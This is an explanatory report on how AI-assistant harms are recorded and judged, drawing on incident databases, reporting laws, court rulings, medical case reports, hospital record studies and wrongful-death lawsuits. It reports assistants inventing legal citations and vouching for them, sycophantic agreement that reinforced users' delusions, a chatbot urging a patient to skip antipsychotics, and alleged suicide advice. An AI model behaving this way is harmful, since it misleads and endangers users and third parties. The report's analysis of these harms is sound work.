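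Press attention is uneven too. On the AI Incident Database's ChatGPT page, the number of source documents per incident ranges from 1 to 47. The 47 documents concern a mass shooting at Florida State University. Victims' families allege that the accused used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Only one document covers a report that ChatGPT's Mac app had stored users' conversations in unencrypted files.

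The ten customers harmed each year in the pharmacy example would probably not appear in any of these databases. A case would be recorded only if the customer connected a bleeding ulcer with an answer read a week earlier, and a journalist or lawyer then took an interest. Li and colleagues also point out that people may hide their use of AI at work, and that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development.

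Harms that build up slowly are also missing, because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both record specific events, and nobody can say exactly when a user became dependent on an assistant or lost the habit of thinking critically. Li and colleagues suggest that such harms may fall mainly on users. If so, the finding that most harm falls on people other than users may partly reflect which harms the databases can record.

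Severity is difficult to measure even for recorded incidents. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A score based on only ten incidents is imprecise, but it is a reason to be wary of charts that rank incidents by severity.

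*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including revealing new risks, preventing past harms from recurring and estimating risks for insurers. These collections cannot supply the rates that insurers need, but they can still help a team writing a hazard list, because one credible case is enough to show that the list is missing something. The two hospital teams discovered such gaps when incident reports included omitted doses.

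### The comparison with aviation

The AI Incident Database compares its work with that of the aviation industry, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the database. Calculating that figure requires a fairly complete count of deaths and a measure of how far people flew. Researchers studying assistants have no comparable count of harms or measure of use.

Aviation also separates accident reports from voluntary reports of mistakes. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify investigators of an accident immediately. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Like the AI databases, these voluntary reports cannot show how often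 a problem occurs, but investigators can compare them with compulsory accident reports and records of flights.

Li and colleagues mention a confidential AI incident repository under development at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Confidentiality might persuade deployers to share problems that would embarrass them in public. It would do less to encourage reports from users, who often cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. Unlike a pilot, who knows when another aircraft has come too close, the pharmacy's customer may never learn that the answer was false.

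### Legal duties to report

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

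Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A product such as the wellness company's assistant may well fall outside the high-risk category. Any report of the user's collapse would then have to come from the model's developer, which might never hear about it.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and cases where a developer loses control of a model or its files and someone is killed or injured as a result. One user's suicide after months of conversation with a model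 would probably not qualify. The reports are confidential, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours and was due to take effect in January 2027.

California's separate law on companion chatbots more directly addresses the harms that families have alleged. From July 2027, it requires operators to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An operator could report a high number because many of its users are in distress or because its assistant refers people who are fine. The total also leaves out users who needed a referral but did not receive one.

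## Court rulings on false statements by assistants

An incident database can record an untested allegation, but a court gives the other side a chance to dispute it before deciding what happened and who is responsible. Most rulings on assistants' false statements concern legal documents that cite nonexistent cases.

### From Mata to the suspensions of 2026

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for research. According to Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers filed what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had answered that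 they were.

In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel held that the lawyers had abandoned their "gatekeeping role", the duty to make sure their filings are accurate, though he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whom the brief had falsely named as an author. He penalized them for their bad faith after the problem came to light as well as for the original mistake. Mata lost because he had sued too late, so the invented cases probably did not change the outcome.

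The leading English ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In the first, a homeless man's case against a London council, his barrister cited five invented authorities. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done that research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court could have begun contempt proceedings against the barrister but referred her to her regulator. It also said that guidance to lawyers alone was not enough.

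Penalties have since become much heavier. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When asked for copies, she sent the federal court 1,395 pages that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. She was suspended partly for neglecting other clients, two of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her that was unrelated to AI.

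In June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers who had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, barring them from practising before it for six months, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The Board of Immigration Appeals imposed a matching suspension from the immigration courts on one of them in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026). *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reports that a Mississippi court disqualified all four lawyers in a single case.

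### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started a database of court cases involving hallucinated material in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, although he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. If an opponent spots a fake citation and the case settles before a judge mentions it, the database would not normally include the case.

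The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 logged so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. That may be right, but recent quarters are also the least complete. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and grew by 150 over about six weeks. At least 33 of those additions were apparently decisions from earlier quarters, since only 117 cases date from the fourth, so the earlier figures will probably keep rising.

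Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. An entry does not necessarily mean that someone was punished, and only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Among those with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

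A smaller British collection has a similar mix. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64 per cent of his 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18 per cent to lawyers or their firms. He includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

### Who pays for an invented case

Castel's order described several harms from fake precedents. Opponents spend time and money exposing them, judges have less time for other cases, and clients may be deprived of arguments that real precedents would have supported.

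Courts can make the lawyer repay some of this. In Ayinde's case, a judge had earlier ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. The largest sum in Vaquill AI's count was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supported, which the court called a cover-up. Nobody compensates the courts for their own extra work. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority declined to punish a lawyer for hallucinated citations, and a dissenting judge objected that the errors had made the court's work harder.

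Harm to clients is harder to establish. The court in the Cleveland case declined to hold the client in contempt. The clients in Mississippi had to find new lawyers, regardless of their own role. The stakes are higher in criminal cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief containing police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. People who represent themselves bear the whole loss. For example, an early entry in Charlotin's database records that a court dismissed a complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees.

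### Why warnings have not stopped it

In a fault tree, the harm in these cases would sit above an AND gate, because the assistant has to invent a citation and somebody has to file it unchecked. Preventing either event would prevent the harm, and the second looks easy to prevent, because anyone with a legal database can look up a case by name.

The two failures are linked, though, because lawyers may check less when a tool makes fewer mistakes. This automation bias can cancel an improvement in the model. In an invented example, a tool puts a fake case in 10 per cent of briefs and lawyers fail to check 10 per cent of briefs, chosen at random. One brief in 100 then reaches the court with a fake. If a better tool invents cases in only 2 per cent of briefs, but lawyers trust it so much that they leave half unchecked, the rate is still one in 100.

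Tools sold to lawyers may encourage such trust. Vaquill AI reports that in April 2026 a lawyer before the Sixth Circuit admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw, and that the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that leading legal research tools hallucinated in between 17 and 33 per cent of test queries. Its definition of hallucination included answers that cited a real source for a claim the source did not support, so the figures are not rates of invented cases. The products have also changed since the study.

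Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Such warnings target lawyers, who are a minority of the people in both collections. They can also miss the person who used the tool, such as the client in *Al-Haroun* or the Ninth Circuit lawyers' brief writers. Some users may not realise they are consulting an assistant. A blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), quotes the Guardian's account of a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search.

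Lawyers who have been caught citing fake cases may still not check their citations properly. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a legal team whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, counsel in a New York appeal filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and then told the court that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate.

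An automatic check would depend less on anyone's diligence. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider whether courts could verify citations as documents arrive. A lookup would easily catch a case that does not exist, but it would miss a real case that has been misrepresented. The Cleveland lawyer misrepresented seven real cases and invented four. Catching misrepresentations requires a person or software to read the decision.

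### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An airline's customer, unlike a lawyer, has no professional duty to check what a chatbot says. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that a customer who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, but that page said the airline would not reduce the fare after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the refund within a week.

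Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt declined it and claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares, in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the right information through the link the chatbot provided. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not give Rivers a copy of them.

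Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a business that owes a customer a duty of care must compensate the customer for a loss caused by reasonable reliance on its careless false statement. He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02.

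Nobody showed that the chatbot was a language model, although commentators often cite the case as an early loss caused by generative AI. Rivers remarked that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of system it was. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may well have returned a sentence that an employee had written. The case is therefore a poor example of hallucination, but it is a useful guide to a deployer's responsibility because the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally whether or not the chatbot was a language model.

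### Walters v. OpenAI

A false statement can also hurt somebody who never used the assistant. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his case as apparently the first of its kind.

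OpenAI won the case in May 2025 without a trial, although the summary was false. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that OpenAI had warned ChatGPT users about inaccurate answers and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary.

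The claim would also have failed on two further grounds. Walters could not recover damages, and he could not prove fault, either as negligence or as "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the risk that it is. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says the court adopted all of the firm's arguments. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court refused to hold a developer liable for every hallucination simply because its model produces them. He also reads the ruling as implying that a developer's efforts to reduce hallucinations rule out actual malice.

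In safety terms, Walters's case was close to a near miss, because the only known reader checked the summary. A court could rule differently if an employer believed a similar summary and withdrew a job offer. A general warning about accuracy would then be a weaker defence, and the plaintiff would have a measurable loss.

Later disputes have not resolved the question. In August 2025 Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, an activist who alleged that its assistant had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, so no court ruled on fault or damage. The following month, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its assistant, Grok, about how a campaign group was funded. The order barred xAI from repeating the claim, and the group did not have to prove that it had lost money.

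### Judgments as evidence

| Case | Who relied on the false statement | Loss the court identified | Was a language model the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Mata's lawyers | Time and money of the opponent and the court | Yes, ChatGPT |
| *Ayinde* | The barrister | The council's wasted legal costs | Never established |
| *Moffatt* | The customer | C$650.88 in overpaid fares | Never established |
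| *Walters* | Nobody | None recoverable | Yes, ChatGPT |

A judgment is strong evidence on the points the parties had reason to dispute. In *Moffatt*, the parties disputed what the chatbot had told the customer and who should bear the cost. Nobody examined how the software produced its answer, because that made no difference to the outcome. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI to write the document. The High Court concluded that either the denial was untrue or she had cited fake cases deliberately, and it did not need to decide which. Of the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so an engineer could not use them to compare products.

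The size of a penalty is also a poor measure of how serious the assistant's error was. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 cases and found that the error set a baseline, but candour, delay and concealment often determined how severe the consequences became. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and told her that she would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

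Court decisions also don't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides the number of US entries by the about 40 million lawsuits filed since 2023 and gets one in 41,000. But that total includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI, and the entries leave out fakes that nobody noticed, so the true rate for AI-assisted filings could be far higher.

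Invented citations are unusually likely to be discovered because opposing lawyers are paid to read the document and can look up each case. Other false answers rarely get this scrutiny. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, a loss with an exact price, and access to a tribunal cheap enough to make C$880 worth pursuing. Even with a screenshot, the pharmacy's customer would have to persuade a court that the false answer caused the ulcer to bleed.

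## Medical case reports and patient records

Doctors can sometimes determine the cause of an injury better than a court can, because they can test a patient's blood, ask what the patient took and watch what happens when the patient stops taking it. They publish some of their findings as *case reports*, which describe one patient or a few.

### Bromide in place of table salt

The best-known case report about an assistant is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). It describes a 60-year-old man with no earlier psychiatric or medical history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) can do, was surprised that all the advice was about cutting sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT,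 he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

He did not mention this at first, so the doctors had to work from his blood tests. The laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors also calculate the *anion gap*, which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate and is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21, which suggested that the chloride reading was wrong. The laboratory's electrode registers bromide as chloride when bromide levels are high. Once the doctors had ruled out aspirin and high blood fats, bromide poisoning, or *bromism*, was the most likely explanation. A separate test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range.

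Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape. The hospital detained him and gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He improved over three weeks, came off the drug before going home and was still well two weeks later.

The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. Doctors in the early 20th century knew bromism well, his dose was very large, and he recovered as his blood chemistry returned to normal. His very restricted diet had also left him short of vitamin B12 and folate, so bromide may not explain every symptom.

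ChatGPT's part is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. The patient recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the patient received one. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* goes further than the doctors did, reporting that the chatbot suggested the swap.

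If the answer was about cleaning, it may have been accurate. In guide-word terms, the failure would then be an omission, and asking the user "What is it for?" might have prevented the poisoning.

### A day's delay before hospital

In a second case, the doctors did have the patient's question and ChatGPT's reply. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man treated in Switzerland who had seen double several times after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who performed the procedure had told him that the symptoms were harmless but that he should see a doctor or go to hospital if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was possible, that he should tell his doctor, and that in most cases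 the problem would pass on its own.

He stayed at home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later, after a third episode. Scans showed no stroke, and the remaining symptoms, in his left hand, cleared within an hour of his arrival at the stroke unit. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. They changed his medicines and sent him home after two days with no lasting damage.

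When Saenger and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT, "Could this be a stroke?", they got advice not to delay seeking care. The patient had thought of a stroke but left it out of his question because he hoped for an answer that would spare him the trip.

The report's title, which attributes the delay to ChatGPT, oversimplifies the case. A doctor had already reassured the patient, and ChatGPT's reply told him to contact one. But he had instructions to seek help if the symptoms returned, and he decided against it after reading the reply. In *Nonspecific symptoms post-pulmonary vein isolation*, the report's lead author, Sänger (2024), later answered a letter that had raised the possibility of overdiagnosis.

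### Delusions during heavy chatbot use

Most of the other case reports come from psychiatrists and describe psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, or fixed false beliefs. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After a long spell on call without sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. GPT-4o replied that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. She kept pressing through another sleepless night, and it wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was "not crazy". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother.

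Four other reports describe comparable patients. Shah and Morrin (*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, 2026) had a transcript of their patient's conversation with ChatGPT, which continued until he was waiting in the emergency department. Aquilina (*Digital Echo Chambers*, 2026) describes a girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, 2026) learned about their patient's chatbot, which he called Noah, from a support worker he trusted. Caldwell and Ho (*Machine Madness*, 2025) relied on what the patient and his father told them.

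| Patient | Earlier history | Drugs, illness and sleep | What the assistant reportedly told the patient | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, attention deficit disorder | Prescribed stimulant; a "36-hour sleep deficit" | She could build an AI that sounded like her brother | Recovered in a week, relapsed three months later, recovered again |
| Man, 30s | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol; about 5 hours' sleep in six nights | He was having a spiritual awakening | Recovered after two hospital stays |
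| Man, 19 | Social anxiety, then psychosis | Skipped doses of his antipsychotic | He was right that "all chemicals are poisons" | Delusions weakened over three months on injections |
| Girl, 13 | Anxiety, low mood, suicidal thoughts | Probable virus, energy drinks; a week of total insomnia | A boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and she had supernatural powers | Mania cleared in three weeks, depression followed |
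| Man, 41 | Psychosis caused by drugs | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone; very little sleep | Not reported | Declined treatment and left the next day |

Newspapers often call such cases "AI psychosis", but doctors have no agreed criteria for diagnosing it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats the related term "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of cases in which symptoms began or worsened during chatbot use. The patients in the table received ordinary diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder for the girl and a drug-induced manic episode for the man in his 30s. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who helped write up the 26-year-old's case, objects in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the term "AI psychosis" implies a cause nobody has established.

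### How agreement could strengthen a delusion

In the proposed mechanism, the user offers an unusual idea, the assistant agrees and adds to it, and the user comes back with an expanded version. A similar loop was behind the diabetic user's increasingly long fasts.

Shah and Morrin's transcript shows several turns of this kind. When their patient asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, and treated his asking as a good sign. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were correct for his situation. Each question could have been the start of a doubt. ChatGPT also told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, so its replies were not uniformly reckless. But the patient later wrote that he had begun to ignore his family,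 friends and doctors, who were the people most likely to contradict ChatGPT.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy and hallucination cause this damage together with a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use.

Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom rather than a cause. He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Someone who is becoming manic may likewise talk to a chatbot all night because they are awake, excited and full of ideas. A chatbot may also hasten or worsen an episode that was coming anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

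The 26-year-old's relapse gives some support to the sceptics. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues also point out that delusions have long incorporated new technology. Still, they conclude from her chat logs that the assistant helped form her first delusion in a way that a television or radio could not have.

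The 19-year-old was certainly ill before he began spending most evenings with Noah, because his doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. When he worried about the drug, Noah encouraged him to skip doses. An assistant can therefore do harm by encouraging someone to skip medication, even if it never gives anyone a delusion. For a safety team, "user stops prescribed medicine on the assistant's advice" is a more usable entry than "user becomes psychotic".

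Some harm may not show up in any single reply. Sarma mentions a colleague's patient who worries about her health and describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each time she gets the reasonable reply that the ache sounds normal, along with the symptoms that would justify calling a doctor. The repetition may be making her anxiety worse, but a reviewer who checked each reply separately would find nothing wrong.

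### Timing, dose and other causes

Doctors have long had to judge from single cases whether a drug harmed a patient. A checklist by Murad and colleagues, reproduced in *Dengue and Acute Pancreatitis*, covers whether the report rules out other causes, whether the effect grew with the dose, and whether it came back when the patient was exposed to the suspected cause again. Shah and Morrin's patient is a good case for testing the checklist because the record is unusually detailed.

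The patient took the drugs at a recreational event, and the recorded conversation began afterwards. His symptoms and his chatbot use then escalated together for about a week. This order makes the drugs the more likely trigger, though the chatbot may have made things worse.

He had taken about 10 grams of dried mushrooms, 5 millilitres of liquid psilocybin, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. His partner described long and emotionally intense conversations with the chatbot, but Shah and Morrin don't report how many hours or messages these involved, so the amount of use can't be compared with his symptoms.

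The patient's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he improved over two weeks in hospital. During that time he was also sleeping again, taking an antipsychotic, seeing a psychologist and staying off drugs, so nobody can tell which change helped.

Besides the drugs and lack of sleep, other possible causes were his gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

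The evidence is better for a narrower effect, that the chatbot influenced his refusal of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in the emergency department. He said its advice had influenced him, and the transcript contains that advice. But he refused the drug again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrict his use of the chatbot, so he might have refused it the first time anyway.

Single cases can sometimes support a much firmer conclusion. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* reviews cases of mania after antibiotics. Symptoms began about four days after the first dose, and every patient recovered after stopping the drug. All five patients who took it again became ill again. The 26-year-old's relapse after she returned to ChatGPT slightly resembles these repeat exposures, but she had also resumed her stimulant, stopped her antipsychotic and lost sleep on a flight.

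A good case report can show that a harm is possible and describe how it could come about. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, give the example of thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children. The first published medical warning was a letter to the *Lancet* in 1961, and reports of further cases soon followed. But they stress that a case report gives a numerator with no denominator. It also has no comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people in a country have a first psychotic episode each year and that one adult in ten uses chatbots heavily. About 10,000 of those patients would be heavy users even if chatbots had no effect, and a psychiatrist could write a case report about any of them.

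Doctors also choose which cases to publish. A patient whom ChatGPT sends to hospital in good time is unlikely to become a case report.

### Searching the records of whole hospitals

Patient records can at least show how many people a health service treated. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search for cases in the records of one Danish region's psychiatric service from September 2022 to June 2025. The records covered 53,974 patients and more than 10 million notes. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

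They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note separately and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Smaller numbers had problems such as mania, obsessions or anxiety. In other notes, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

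Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07 per cent, but the true rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients could be higher or lower. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search will have missed cases. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". However, the 38 cases were only "compatible with harm", and some of the patients might have been just as ill without a chatbot. The records cannot show which of these errors is larger.

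A larger American study followed in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center since December 2022. They selected patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups.

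| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in a way that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Had delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The first group makes up 0.013 per cent of patients. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things in different populations, though Bergson and colleagues say they converge. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, but doctors may also ask more about recent habits when the illness is new, which would produce the same pattern.

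Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In another six, AI had become the subject of the delusion. Most of the patients had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medicines before. This fits Sarma's view that chatbots are rarely the sole cause. However, the raters worked from doctors' notes, without chat logs, and used categories that nobody has clinically validated.

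Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of the problem.

Researchers can run trials of medical advice, but they could hardly assign people at risk of psychosis to use a flattering assistant. Sarma's group is instead asking patients at his university's clinics for their chat logs, to compare with what doctors know about their mental health. Even a large observational study could mislead. The review of drug-induced mania describes one covering the whole Swedish population, in which adolescents who took the antibiotic doxycycline were about twice as likely to be diagnosed later with mania or bipolar disorder. The researchers judged that the drug was probably not the cause, because other kinds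 of antibiotic showed similar associations. A comparable check for chatbots would be whether psychosis is just as common among people who spend their nights playing video games.

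## Lawsuits over deaths, violence and psychological injury

Doctors who write case reports often have to guess what a chatbot told their patient, but lawyers who sue over a death usually have at least part of the conversation. A court can also order the company to hand over internal records. But a *complaint*, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only one side's account, and a judge who lets the suit proceed has usually decided only that the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true.

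### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's Character.AI app lets users talk with invented characters. Her lawyers call the suit the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she alleged that Character Technologies designed predatory chatbots and marketed them to minors, and that the chatbots led to her son's death.

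Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including wrongful death. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, says Conway kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product.

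AI Productivity reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' mental health, including Garcia's. The parties in that case settled before any court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death. A settlement is not a finding of fault and sets no precedent.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself, and detected the danger he was in but did not end the conversation (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The model was GPT-4o, which is known for sycophancy.

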